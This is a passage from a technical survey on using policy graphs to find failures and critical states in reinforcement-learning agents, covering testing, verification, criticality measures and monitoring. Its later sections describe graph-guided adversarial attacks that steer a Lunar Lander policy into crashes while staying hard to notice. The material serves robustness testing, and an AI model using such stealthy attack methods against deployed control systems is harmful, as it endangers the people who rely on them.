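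The direct remedy is to try the other actions in a simulator. Nowak sends the agent to places where it has little experience by giving each action in each node a bonus of β/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the agent has tried it there. An untried action gets the full β, and one tried 99 times gets a tenth of it. The bonus also spreads backwards along the graph, so the agent will cross familiar nodes to reach an untried action. In three tasks involving keys, doors and obstacles, agents trained this way found the goal in all ten training runs of each task, while ordinary DQN agents found it in six, four and one of the ten runs.

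Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues (2023) fill gaps differently in *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*. Their method, CASTLE, clusters the recorded states and uses a version of Alergia to learn a model that gives the probability of each next state for each action. A program then computes the actions most likely to succeed according to the model. The researchers run these actions in the real environment, add the new episodes to the data and learn the model again. Plans tend to fail where the model is wrong, and the resulting episodes help to correct it.

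*Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) describes a model for Lunar Lander built from 2,500 episodes from a trained agent, then extended with 25 rounds of 50 episodes. The final model had about 1,100 states. Plans made with it landed the craft in 81 per cent of attempts when the researchers designed the state description partly by hand, and in 35 per cent when they used an automatic method. How much a model can show about actions the agent did not take therefore depends heavily on how the analyst describes states.

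CASTLE keeps a separate set of probabilities for each action, so exploratory moves do not distort its model. An analyst who adds exploratory runs to an ordinary policy graph should draw the arrows from those runs in a different colour and leave the runs out of the agent's failure rate.

### Arrows deleted from the drawing

Unlike the other losses, pruning discards evidence the analyst already has, and it can hide much more failure than the cut-off suggests. Suppose an agent has to pass through 20 nodes in a row, with a 5 per cent chance of falling into a failure node at each one. It fails 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). A rule that removes arrows with a probability below 0.1, like the one Baram and colleagues use, deletes all 20 routes to failure, so the agent appears to succeed every time.

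A cut-off on probability also doesn't account for how much evidence supports an arrow. It removes an arrow with a probability of 0.05 that was observed 500 times in 10,000 departures from a node, but keeps an arrow with a probability of 0.5 that was observed once in two departures. Nowak instead sets a minimum number of times the agent must have tried an action in a node. If the action meets it, all its observed outcomes stay in the graph, including the rare ones. This rule suits planning but is less suited to failure analysis, because the nodes just before a rare crash may have too few visits to meet the minimum.

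Redirecting rare arrows to a single node labelled "rare" is a safer way to simplify the drawing than deleting them. In the example, 64 per cent of runs would end at that node, which would be hard to overlook. The analyst can also keep every arrow that leads towards a failure node, whatever its probability.

### Stable clusters can still be wrong

Many graphs, including those of Baram and colleagues, start from a t-SNE map, whose layout depends on a random starting arrangement. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters in CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. They collected nearly 25,000 states from a trained agent that acted at random a fifth of the time. When they halved the number of states, the t-SNE map changed drastically, and it changed again when they used a different random seed. The only change in the map learned by their own clustering module was the loss of some points.

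The researchers compared the maps by eye, so it is hard to tell what their result implies for policy graphs. A t-SNE map can look completely different because whole clusters of points have moved, even though each cluster still contains the same states. A graph built from those clusters would hardly change. A better test would check whether pairs of states that share a cluster on one map also share one on the other. The adjusted Rand index measures this, with 1 for identical clusters and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. An analyst can also rebuild the graph with ten seeds and see how much the failure risks change.

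The learned map's stability is expected, because the trained module is a fixed formula that doesn't depend on the other states or the plotting seed. Zhang and colleagues did not report in this comparison whether training the agent again would produce the same map.

Any fixed formula for grouping states would pass the same test, even a bad one. Grouping lander states by height alone gives the same clusters every time, but puts upright and tumbling craft in the same node. Nowak tested similar omissions in DoorKey, where an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Nowak's nodes record the agent's position and direction, what it is carrying and the state of the door. One test removed the direction, and another kept only the position and the carried object. Both rules are stable, but a policy that followed either graph never reached the goal. Along the best route, 39 per cent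 of the merged nodes in one version and 50 per cent in the other contained states that needed conflicting actions.

Nowak distinguishes a wrong abstraction from missing support. An abstraction is wrong if it merges states that lead to different places. Support is missing if the agent has never made a transition that the analyst needs to know about. More rollouts add support but cannot separate states that the grouping rule treats as identical. Finer nodes can separate those states but leave fewer observations per node. Nowak adds that a plan can also fail because the agent cannot reliably carry out one of its steps, but the experiments did not test this.

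To detect a wrong abstraction, Nowak calculates how often an action in a node leads to its most common next node:

c(z, u) = N(z, u, most common next node) / N(z, u)

Here N(z, u) is the number of times the agent took action u in node z. In a deterministic environment, a sound abstraction scores exactly 1. In PointMaze, where a ball rolls through a maze that Nowak divided into square cells, the average score was 0.59. The cells don't include the ball's speed, so a push in the same direction from the same cell can have different results. A low score is harder to interpret in an environment with gusts or other chance events, because even a perfect grouping would produce one. The score is computed only from transitions in the data, so even a score of 1 doesn't rule out missing support.

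### Building every reachable state

Engineers can avoid sampling altogether if they have a complete model of the environment, with the probability of every outcome of every action. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use a tool called COOL-MC, which works as follows:

1. Start from the initial state and ask the policy for its action.
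2. Add every state to which that action can lead, with its probability.
3. Ask the policy for its action in each new state, and continue until no new states appear.
4. Pass the resulting Markov chain to Storm, the checking program that Hudák and colleagues also used, with a question such as "Is the probability of reaching an unsafe state below 0.1?"

The chain is a policy graph before any grouping or pruning. It includes even transitions that happen once in a billion steps, and Storm's result is exact for that policy, model and question. Gross and Spieker checked a taxi agent that has to deliver passengers before it runs out of fuel, and found that it completes two jobs with probability 1, which no number of successful rollouts could have established.

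They also checked a cleaning robot and found a probability of 0.6 that it would run out of energy and 0.02 that it would make a wrong room switch. They had run the robot for 100 episodes to measure its average reward. A fault with a probability of 0.02 has a 13 per cent chance of never appearing in 100 episodes.

The main obstacle is the number of states and transitions. The taxi check involved 12 states for one job but 206 for two, because every passenger after the first can appear at any of four places. For the lander, dividing each of the six continuous measurements into 100 intervals and including the two leg contacts gives 4 trillion combinations. The agent would reach only some of them, but even one in 1,000 would be 4 billion states. Dividing the measurements also reintroduces abstraction, because the guarantee would then apply to a lander that jumps between intervals, not to the original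 simulator.

Even an exact chain contains only the actions the policy chooses. An analyst can use it to prove that the taxi never runs out of fuel when it follows its policy, but not to find out what would happen if a control fault made it turn the wrong way. That would require expanding the other actions too, which adds many more states.

### Searching for failures

When engineers can't build an exact model, they can use their simulator time to search for failures instead of recording typical behaviour. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, which uses a genetic algorithm to generate failing episodes. In Cart Pole, it starts with 1,500 ordinary episodes and favours those with low reward, those with low certainty in the agent's choice of actions, and those that a classifier predicts are likely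 to fail. The classifier's only input is which abstract states an episode visits. Two states belong to the same abstract state if, for every action, their Q-values fall in the same interval.

The search then creates new episodes in two ways. It can alter a state slightly, for example by changing the angle of the pole, and let the agent continue from there. It can also take two episodes that pass through the same abstract state and swap the parts that follow. The resulting path exists in the policy graph, but no single rollout took it. It may be an artefact of how states were grouped, so the researchers run the final candidates to check whether the agent behaves that way.

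They compared STARLA with random testing for the same number of episodes, repeating the search 20 times. The larger budgets in the table include the episodes STARLA starts from:

| Task | Episodes | Failures, random testing | Failures, STARLA | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 5,441 | 1,789 | 2,367 | 32.3% |
| Cart Pole | 6,941 | 2,291 | 2,861 | 24.9% |
| Mountain Car | 2,948 | 390 | 466 | 19.5% |
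| Mountain Car | 4,448 | 591 | 657 | 11.2% |

The differences are statistically clear, but the failures were not rare. In Cart Pole, failure meant that the cart left its track, which happened in a third of the random episodes. In Mountain Car, the car crossed the left border in 13 per cent of them. An ordinary policy graph built from 50 episodes would almost certainly have shown both faults. The experiment therefore shows that STARLA produces more failing episodes from weak agents, but not that it finds failures that rollouts miss. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that using reward to guide the search works poorly on well-trained agents because their rewards stay high.

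Some of the failures STARLA finds may also be unrealistic. If the agent departs from a candidate episode, Zolfagharian and colleagues replace what it observes with the state stored in the episode, and reject the candidate only if the agent still chooses a different action. They defend this by pointing out that 94 per cent of the replaced Cart Pole states had a cosine distance below 0.25 from the real ones. But cosine distance ignores size, so a state with the pole leaning by 1 degree and one with it leaning by 10 have a distance of zero if the second state's other three measurements are also ten times larger.

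### Starting the agent in danger

A good agent rarely reaches dangerous states by itself, so another way to test it is to start it in or near one. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that first solves the task without the agent, by trying actions one after another and backing up whenever they lead to failure. The points where the search has to back up mark boundary states, where failure is still avoidable but one action can make it certain. The tester replays the solution up to a boundary state, or to a point just before or after it, and then hands control to the agent. The researchers applied the method to agents trained to play Super Mario Bros.

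When actions have random outcomes, the search has to repeat each one. To see an outcome of probability p at least once with confidence c, it needs

log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

repetitions, which is the same calculation as for the 500 lander episodes. For p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, the answer is 22. The researchers state that this is enough to observe all possible states with 90 per cent confidence, but it holds only for a single outcome. If an action has ten equally likely outcomes, the chance of seeing all ten in 22 attempts is about 30 per cent. The search can therefore miss boundary states too.

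Muškardin describes a related test that uses CASTLE's models to compare two agents. The researchers chose ten clusters that the agent visits often and where its Q-values suggest the choice of action matters. In each run, they used the model to steer the simulator into one of these clusters, let one of the agents take over and recorded whether it failed. They did up to 8,000 runs per cluster.

The two Cart Pole agents had perfect scores in ordinary episodes, so graphs of their rollouts would have shown no failures. Yet both failed some of the tests. Their failure rates differed significantly in six of the ten clusters, and the DQN agent did worse in all six. In Lunar Lander, the agents' failure rates differed in eight clusters. The PPO agent did worse in all eight, although its average reward was slightly higher (283 versus 280).

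The researchers checked for a significant difference after every run and stopped as soon as they found one. With thousands of checks at the 5 per cent level, two identical agents would often seem to differ. The consistent direction of the results is better evidence. If the agents were equally good, eight differences would all point the same way only once in 128 cases, and six would do so once in 32.

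A failure in these tests might not occur in use. Muškardin confirmed that both agents reach all ten clusters on their own, but the model may steer the craft into a part of a cluster that the agents avoid, and recovery may be impossible from some states. Comparing two agents helps with the second problem, since both would fail from such a state.

Testers also need to know when they have searched enough. The number of the network's neurons that the tests activate is a poor guide. *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL* (2024) reports that tests chosen with a learned model of Super Mario Bros. found more failures but did not necessarily activate many neurons. MDPFuzz, a testing tool, keeps a test if it reveals a weakness or if the resulting behaviour is new according to a statistical model. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) found severe bugs in the original MDPFuzz code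 and significant differences between that code and the published algorithm, so the coverage figures of such tools also need checking.

### What each method can rule out

| Method | What a failure shows | What finding no failure rules out | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled graph | The agent fails in ordinary runs, at roughly the observed rate | A failure rate above about 3/N after N episodes, under the same conditions | Rollouts |
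| Exact model | The exact probability of that failure | That failure altogether, if the model is right | A complete model with a manageable number of states |
| Search | The agent fails from a particular state or after a particular disturbance | Very little beyond the tests themselves | A simulator that can recreate chosen situations |

A search that finds no failures does not put an upper limit on the failure rate, because its tests are not a random sample of the situations the agent will meet. An analyst can still combine rollouts and search to estimate a rare risk. Suppose a lander drifts fast near the ground in 2 per cent of episodes and crashes in a tenth of those, for an overall crash rate of 0.2 per cent. A run of 500 ordinary episodes has a 37 per cent chance of containing no crash, but about ten of the episodes will contain a fast drift. If the analyst saves the simulator's state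 at the start of each drift and restarts from it 50 times with different gusts, about 50 of the 500 restarts will crash. Multiplying the drift rate by the crash rate among restarts gives 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, which matches the overall crash rate.

The saved states have to come from the agent's own episodes, since a drift that a tester invents may be easier or harder to survive. The 500 restarts cover only ten drifts, so the estimate is less certain than one from 500 separate drifts would be. It also leaves out any kind of drift that the agent enters once in 10,000 episodes.

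## Finding critical points and failure regions in the graph

Failure regions follow directly from the nodes' failure probabilities, but transition counts alone are not enough to identify critical points. Researchers have proposed several measures of how critical a state is, and these often identify different states as critical.

### Measures of how much the action matters

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, give two tests for a critical state. One, similar to the entropy measure in CAPS, is whether the policy's action entropy is below a threshold. The other test uses Q-values:

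maxₐ Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

The left side is the expected loss from choosing one action at random instead of the best one, and t is a threshold the analyst sets.

The entropy test works only if the policy acts randomly wherever the choice doesn't matter. Ordinary training doesn't encourage this, and can produce a nearly deterministic policy for which every state appears critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used soft actor-critic, which rewards randomness as well as success. Even then, they found Q-values more reliable, because an agent can exploit quirks of the simulator to raise its entropy. For example, if the simulator caps steering commands at a limit, the agent can choose at random among commands beyond the limit, which all have the same effect.

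Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, instead compute the variance of each state's Q-values over all actions and mark the top 10 per cent of states as critical. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) starts with the difference between a state's highest and lowest Q-values, then gives more weight to states close to the goal, as measured by their value. This weighting suits a summary of successful behaviour, but in a search for failures it would give too little weight to states where the agent is in trouble, because their values are low.

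These measures can disagree when only one action is disastrous. Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car on an empty, straight road, where most actions are harmless but a sudden turn could hit a wall. Suppose the car has 20 possible actions, and compare the road with a junction where half of them cause a moderate loss:

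| Situation | Expected returns | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 0 for 19 actions, −100 for one | 100 | 5 | 21.8 |
| Junction | 0 for 10 actions, −50 for 10 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The road is more critical by best minus worst, but the junction is more critical by the other two measures. Best minus worst suits an analyst worried about an adversary choosing the action, while best minus average suits one worried about faults that produce random actions.

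Spielberg and Azaria also suggest weighting each action by how likely the policy is to take it. If the driver swerves once in a million times, the weighted variance on the road is only about 0.01. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a similar measure for language-model agents that answer questions by searching the web. At each of 294 states, they resampled the agent's action, let it continue without further randomness and calculated the standard deviation of the final reward. The choice of action made almost no difference in over half the states, while the standard deviation was above 0.4 in about 10 per cent.

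The states that mattered most tended to have higher entropy, so Shen and colleagues treat high entropy as the sign of a critical state, the opposite of Huang and colleagues' test. Both tests can be right because they define criticality differently. Huang and colleagues measure how much harm a wrong action would do, whereas Shen and colleagues measure how strongly the result depends on randomness in the agent's choice of action. If a car always brakes at a red light, the state is critical by the first definition but has zero criticality by the second.

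### The same lander in four situations

Suppose a lander has learned to correct a tilt to the left but not a tilt to the right. In either case, only firing the correct side engine prevents a crash. Confidence here means the probability of the policy's most likely action.

| Situation | Q-values of the four actions | Confidence | Action entropy (bits) | Best minus average Q | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
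| High and upright | 100, 99, 99, 98 | 97% | 0.24 | 1 | 0% |
| Tilted left | 80, −100, −100, −100 | 97% | 0.24 | 135 | 3% |
| Tilted right | 80, −100, −100, −100 | 25% | 2 | 135 | 75% |
| Upside down near the ground | −100, −100, −100, −100 | 25% | 2 | 0 | 100% |

An analyst looking for low entropy would mark the upright craft and the left tilt. An analyst using Q-values would mark the two tilts. An analyst looking for either low confidence or high risk would mark the right tilt and the upside-down craft, although nothing can save the upside-down craft.

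The two tilts have the same gap in Q-values, but they call for different responses. The gap can be split in two using V(s), the average of the Q-values weighted by how likely the policy is to take each action:

max Q − average Q = (V − average Q) + (max Q − V)

The first bracket is what the agent would lose if a random action replaced its own. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) calls this loss true criticality and also defines it for several random actions in a row. The second bracket is what the agent would gain by taking the best action. *Critical-State RL* (2026) uses a similar gain, measured against a reference policy, as one of its conditions for identifying critical states during training.

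In the left tilt, V is 0.97 × 80 − 0.03 × 100 = 74.6, so the gap of 135 consists of a possible loss of 129.6 and a possible gain of 5.4. The agent handles this tilt well but is vulnerable to anything that disturbs its choice. In the right tilt, the agent acts at random, so the possible loss is zero and the possible gain is 135. An analyst who measured only true criticality would miss the right tilt, the one situation where the agent is making an avoidable mistake.

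Grouping states can hide critical points too. Suppose a node contains equal numbers of states tilting left and right. Averaging each action's Q-values across the node, as Shefin and colleagues do with their estimates of reward and risk, gives −10 for each side engine and −100 for the other two actions. The gap between the best and average Q-values is then 45, although it is 135 in every state in the node. The analyst should calculate the gap in each state first, then report the average and maximum gap for the node.

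Q-values are also only estimates. If the network has never learned that a side engine can correct a right tilt, it may estimate −100 for every action, and the tilt will go unmarked.

### Bottlenecks and strategic states

Analysts can also look for critical points in the shape of the graph. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, defines bottlenecks as small regions that an agent must pass through to reach a larger part of the state space. One way to find them is to compute each node's betweenness, which measures how many of the shortest paths between other nodes run through it.

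Karino and colleagues object that a bottleneck may not be critical, because an agent that takes a wrong turn there may be able to retrace its steps. In their test maze of 121 cells, a column of cliffs with a single gap separates the start from the goal. Their variance measure was highest in the gap, where a wrong move can send the agent over a cliff. If walls replaced the cliffs, the gap would still be a bottleneck, but a wrong move would delay the agent by only a step or two. A critical state also need not be a bottleneck. For a lander, a dangerous tilt is critical, but most landers never tilt that far.

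Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2023), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, look for points that a particular policy passes through. They call these strategic states and find them in three steps:

1. Give each transition with probability p a length of −log p, so that the shortest path between two states is also the most likely one. Two transitions with probabilities of 0.9 make a path with probability 0.81, which beats a direct transition with probability 0.5.
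2. Group the states into "meta-states" whose members are connected by likely paths.
3. In each meta-state, choose the states that lie on the most paths out of it, with a penalty for choosing two that are close together.

For step 2, each state gets coordinates s based on the lengths of the paths. The algorithm then minimises

Σ [ (s − c)² − η C(s, Φ) ]

where c is the centre of the meta-state Φ, η is a weight, and C(s, Φ) counts the most likely paths that start elsewhere in Φ, pass through s and end outside Φ. If a room has nine squares and a doorway, there are 30 squares outside, and every path out uses the doorway, then C is 9 × 30 = 270 for the doorway.

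In Four Rooms, a game in which an agent walks through a building to a goal, the meta-states were the four rooms and the strategic states were the doors. The method ranked the door leading towards the goal highest. Luss and colleagues contrast strategic states with bottlenecks, which researchers usually find from random movement. A door that the agent never uses can be a bottleneck without being a strategic state. In games with too many states to list, the method considers only states within a set number of moves of a starting position.

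A strategic state shows where the agent is heading but doesn't indicate danger. C doesn't include rewards or the actions the agent rejected, so a safe doorway scores the same as one beside a cliff. An analyst looking for failures could count only the paths that end in a failure node. This would identify states where many paths to failure meet, even if the agent rarely takes any of them.

### ARLIN's analysis of a public Lunar Lander policy

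Tapley and colleagues demonstrated ARLIN on a public Lunar Lander policy trained with PPO. The workflow has six steps:

1. Run the policy for 50,000 time steps and record its observations, actions, rewards and internal data, including activations, action probabilities and value estimates.
2. Use t-SNE to draw a map of the activations, coloured by stage of the episode, by confidence and by action.
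3. Sort the time steps into 20 intermediate clusters (numbered 0 to 19), two starting clusters (20 and 21) and four terminal clusters (22 to 25).
4. Calculate each cluster's average confidence, expected return (the value estimate) and reward.
5. Look at game screens from clusters with unusual averages.
6. Build a SAMDP graph and trace the paths and actions that lead into the terminal clusters.

In MITRE's code for this example, the clustering function receives the recorded data and not the t-SNE map. The map is only for viewing, so distortions in it do not affect the graph. Tapley and colleagues pick out four clusters:

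| Cluster | Averages | Interpretation | Game screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 (start) | Low confidence and expected return | A poor starting position | Not shown |
| 9 (intermediate) | Low reward, high confidence, expected return near zero | A late correction | The craft moves left to get between the flags |
| 23 (terminal) | Low expected return and reward | An expected failure | The craft hits the ground hard and crashes |
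| 24 (terminal) | High expected return, low reward | An unexpected failure | The craft leaves the screen |

The evidence is strongest for clusters 23 and 24, because those episodes ended in failure. At the last step only one reward remains, so the value estimate should be close to that reward. The gap in cluster 24 is therefore direct evidence that the network's estimates were wrong. Criticality measures that rely on those estimates might miss the danger of flying out of bounds.

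The estimates in cluster 23 were roughly right, but perhaps only once the craft was falling too fast to save. To find where it could still have been saved, the analyst has to follow the arrows back from the crash. ARLIN can draw all the moves into the terminal clusters and show the action for each. It can also limit some views to the most probable connections, which carries the same risk as pruning.

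The interpretation of cluster 21 is less certain. MITRE's tutorial suggests that episodes starting there may be more likely to fail, but the lower expected return could also mean a longer flight that uses more fuel. Counting how many recorded episodes from each starting cluster ended in cluster 23 or 24 could help settle this, but the published analysis doesn't include that count. If episodes last 200 to 500 steps, the 50,000 steps contain only 100 to 250 episodes, so there may be few failures to compare.

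The game screens for cluster 9 support the description of the manoeuvre, but they don't show that the landing depended on it. The cluster's low expected return doesn't indicate danger either. Tapley and colleagues explain that expected return tends to fall as an episode goes on, so intermediate clusters with low values usually come late.

Tapley and colleagues also warn that low confidence may mean that the agent had too little training, that the situation is difficult, or that the action has no consequence. High confidence can mean either that a cluster is easy or that it is very important. Q-values would help to separate these cases, but PPO normally learns only state values. An analyst with a simulator can estimate the Q-values by trying each action for one step and adding the reward to the discounted value of the next state, which Huang and colleagues also suggest.

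The code for MITRE's *ARLIN* (2023) appears to be unmaintained. As of April 2025, the latest recorded change to the repository was on 6 February 2024, three months after MITRE created it. The manual is still for version 1.0, and the funding came from a 2023 programme for early-career researchers. The code is open source, so others can adapt it, but MITRE tested it on only one version each of Ubuntu and Python.

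### Stopping runs that resemble past failures

An operator can also use a graph to spot a run that is going wrong. Baram and colleagues tested this with an "eject button". They calculated one set of transition probabilities from an agent's highest-scoring runs and another from its lowest-scoring runs. During each new run, they tracked the agent's path on the SAMDP graph and stopped the run as soon as the path was more likely under the low-scoring set than the high-scoring one.

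Suppose a lander moves from start to hover with probability 0.9 in good runs and 0.6 in bad ones, and from hover to tilt with probability 0.05 in good runs and 0.3 in bad ones. When a lander in a new run reaches hover, the likelihood of its path is 0.9 under good runs and 0.6 under bad ones, so the run continues. If it then tilts, the likelihoods become 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the operator presses the button.

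Baram and colleagues compared the average score of all runs with the average of the runs that the button did not stop, using 60 runs:

| Game | All runs | Runs not stopped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 | +36% |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 | +20% |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 | +4.7% |

The average rose because the button removed runs that would probably have scored badly, not because the policy changed. Baram and colleagues describe the rise as a performance gain. If the button stopped 20 of the 60 Breakout runs, for instance, those runs would have averaged 79 points, since (60 × 293 − 40 × 400) / 20 = 79. The paper does not report how many runs the button stopped.

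The result is still evidence that the graph can identify poor runs before they end, because stopping runs at random would change the average only by chance. The evidence is weakest for Pacman, where the 11-point difference could easily be due to chance. The test also doesn't compare the graph with a simpler rule, such as stopping any run whose score is lower than expected at that point, and it is unclear how early the warnings came.

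Baram and colleagues propose handing control to an expert when the warning comes. This would help only if the expert can do better from that point than the agent would. In the invented Breakout case, the expert would have to finish with more than 79 points on average. Even an accurate warning may be too late to be useful if it comes after the decisive mistake.

### Evidence that a marked region is a real weakness

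Seeing critical states can help people judge an agent. Huang and colleagues showed 60 people two driving policies, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. The policies crashed at similar rates, but the less-trained policy failed in some simple traffic situations. People who saw critical states from both were significantly more likely to say they would take control from the less-trained policy, while those who saw a one-minute drive or random states were not.

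In an earlier study with 72 people, Huang and colleagues used invented sets of critical states for Pong. Trust fell clearly when a set included a wrong action, but not when an important state was missing. A reader may therefore notice a mistake in a marked node but overlook an unmarked dangerous node.

To check whether a state marked as critical really is, the analyst has to change what the agent does. Grushin and colleagues save the simulator at a given moment, replace the agent's next few actions with random ones, and repeat this many times to measure the average loss of reward. They compare this loss with quick estimates, such as the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. For an agent that played Pong almost perfectly, a quick estimate based on action probabilities understated the importance of some situations. An agent's high score therefore doesn't guarantee that estimates based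 on its own outputs will identify the right states.

Grushin and colleagues also calculate a safety margin, the number of random actions an agent can take with roughly 95 per cent confidence that the expected loss will stay within a set limit. In the game Beamrider, 47 per cent of one agent's losses occurred in the 5 per cent of moments with the smallest margins, about nine times as many as random selection would catch. Supervising those moments could prevent up to half of the losses, but only if the losses were still avoidable at that point. They point out that earlier tests of criticality measures mostly checked for false alarms. Finding missed dangers also requires testing states that the measure did not mark as critical.

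*Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) replaces the agent's action in randomly chosen abstract states with a default, such as repeating the previous action. It ranks a state highly if runs tend to succeed when the agent makes its own choice there and fail when the default replaces it. In Cart Pole, the agent kept 90 per cent of its performance when it used its own actions only in the top 31 per cent of states, which accounted for 22 per cent of time steps. With a random ranking, this took 65 per cent of states and 69 per cent of time steps. The method was much less informative in the Atari game Star Gunner, where keeping 90 per cent of performance required the agent's own actions in 99 per cent of time steps.

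Ranking states by how often the agent visits them worked badly. In Cart Pole, the pole is usually near the centre, but the agent's choices matter most when the pole is about to fall. Pouget and colleagues also compared a strong Cart Pole policy with a weak one. The two chose the same action in 80 per cent of the top tenth of states, ranked by how much the choice matters, and differed mostly in lower-ranked states. A weak agent therefore does not necessarily go wrong where the choice matters most.

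To decide whether a marked region is a weakness, an analyst can save states that the agent reached there by itself, restart from each one and compare the results of different actions:

| Agent's own action | Best alternative | Random action | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often fails | Seldom fails | Any result | The agent is making an avoidable mistake |
| Seldom fails | Seldom fails | Often fails | The agent acts well, but a disturbance could cause failure |
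| Often fails | Often fails | Often fails | It is probably too late, so the analyst should look earlier in the run |
| Seldom fails | Seldom fails | Seldom fails | The mark is a false alarm |

For ARLIN's cluster 24, the analyst would restart the lander from a point shortly before it leaves the screen. Suppose it fails in 60 of 100 restarts when it follows its policy, but in only 20 of 100 when it first fires the engine that pushes it back towards the pad. That difference of 40 percentage points has a standard error of about 6, so it is very unlikely to be chance. If the analyst chose that engine after trying several actions, they should repeat the comparison on new saved states. If no action helps, one action may not be enough to turn the lander around, and the analyst should try longer sequences or restart from an earlier point.

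## Whether graph-guided attacks and repairs work

If a policy graph marks real weaknesses, disturbing the agent at the marked nodes should do more harm than disturbing it elsewhere, and protecting it at the marked nodes should prevent more failures.

The node with the highest risk is not always the best one to attack. In the five-node lander graph, the chance of a crash is 0.68 from tilt and 0.068 from hover. Forcing a tilted craft to crash raises its risk by 0.32, to 1. Forcing a hovering craft into tilt raises its risk by 0.61, to 0.68. If one interference is enough to force either move, attacking at hover adds almost twice as much risk, because most tilted craft would have crashed anyway.

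### Steering a lander into a known kind of crash

In *Exploiting explainability for reinforcement learning model assurance*, Tapley and Weissman (2024) used ARLIN to attack a publicly available policy. MITRE's *Adversarial Tutorial* explains the method using the Lunar Lander policy that MITRE had already analysed. The attacker picks a failure cluster, here the hard landings in cluster 23, and uses the graph to find which clusters lead directly into it and by which actions. During an episode, the attacker tracks the agent's current cluster and interferes only in those clusters, forcing the agent to fire the main engine in cluster 7, the right engine in clusters 0, 8 and 16, and the left engine in clusters 11 and 12.

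Both parts of this idea are older than ARLIN. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey of attacks on machine learning, describes "strategically-timed" attacks, which strike only at critical moments, and "enchanting" attacks, which lure an agent into a chosen state. ARLIN's graph supplies both the moments and the target. The tutorial compares it with three simpler attacks:

| Attack | When it interferes | Forced action |
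|---|---|---|
| Worst1 | Every step | The worst action |
| Worst10 | Every tenth step | The worst action |
| Pref75 | When the probabilities of the most and least likely actions differ by more than 0.75 | The worst action |
| ARLIN | In the six clusters next to cluster 23 | The action that usually precedes a crash |

With ARLIN's attack, the lander ended in cluster 23 in 90 per cent of trials. The tutorial gives no such figure for the other attacks or the undisturbed agent, but it describes all the simpler attacks as causing obvious failures. ARLIN's claimed advantage is therefore that its attack is harder to notice. The tutorial does not show that ARLIN's attack causes more crashes than the others.

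The attack looks natural because the graph contains only actions that the agent has taken. MITRE measured this partly with the KL divergence between the attacked and the original action probabilities, over 25 episodes. If an attacker forces a single action a, the divergence at that step is

KL = −ln π(a | s)

An action the policy would have chosen 20 per cent of the time scores 1.6, while one it would have chosen once in 1,000 times scores 6.9. ARLIN had the lowest scores, but the comparison favours it. If "worst" means least probable, as the rule for Pref75 suggests, the other attacks pick the action with the highest divergence by design. Forcing the agent's second most likely action at random moments would have been a stronger baseline. The measures also cover only one step or one episode at a time, whereas an operator who sees a lander crash nine times out of ten will investigate, however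 reasonable each action looks.

It is also unclear whether the forced actions cause the crashes. In cluster 7, the action that precedes a crash is firing the main engine, which normally slows a falling craft, so the graph may be recording the agent's last attempt to avoid crashing. To find out, an experimenter could force other actions in the same six clusters. If the craft still crashed 90 per cent of the time, the choice of action would matter little. Forcing actions equally often in other clusters would show whether the choice of cluster matters.

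### How xSRL attacks and repairs an agent

Shefin and colleagues go further with xSRL, which uses a CAPS graph in both an attack and a repair. The reward and risk figures on the graph's nodes are averages of estimates from two critics, networks that predict future totals for a given state and action. The risk critic estimates the discounted cost of breaking safety rules if the agent takes action a and then follows its policy:

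Q_risk(s, a) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

Here c is the safety cost at each step. The task critic does the same for reward. Both learn from recorded transitions, so the analyst doesn't need access to the policy's network.

The training formula in the paper leaves out the cost and the discount factor. A critic that gave every state the same risk would satisfy it perfectly. A follow-up by Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, prints the full version, which minimises

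½ ( Q_risk(s, a) − [ c + γ E Q_risk(s′, a′) ] )²

The omission is therefore probably a misprint. The search for weaknesses has four steps:

1. Record 500 episodes and build the graph.
2. Mark a state as safety-critical if the policy chooses at least one action there for which Q_risk(s, a) exceeds a threshold, and select the states with the highest risk.
3. Run another 500 episodes in which an adversary, a separate policy trained to cause safety violations, replaces some of the agent's actions at those states.
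4. Build a second graph from the attacked episodes and compare it with the first.

In the Navigation 2 task, the attack reduced the plain agent's safety by about 72 per cent at a 50 per cent attack rate. Safety is the share of the maximum episode length during which the agent acts safely. Shefin and colleagues do not make clear whether the 72 per cent is a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. If the agent had been safe 90 per cent of the time, a relative fall would leave about 25 per cent and a fall in points would leave 18. Their description of the experiment lists attack rates of 0, 25, 75 and 100 per cent, but not the 50 per cent rate for which they report the 72 per cent fall.

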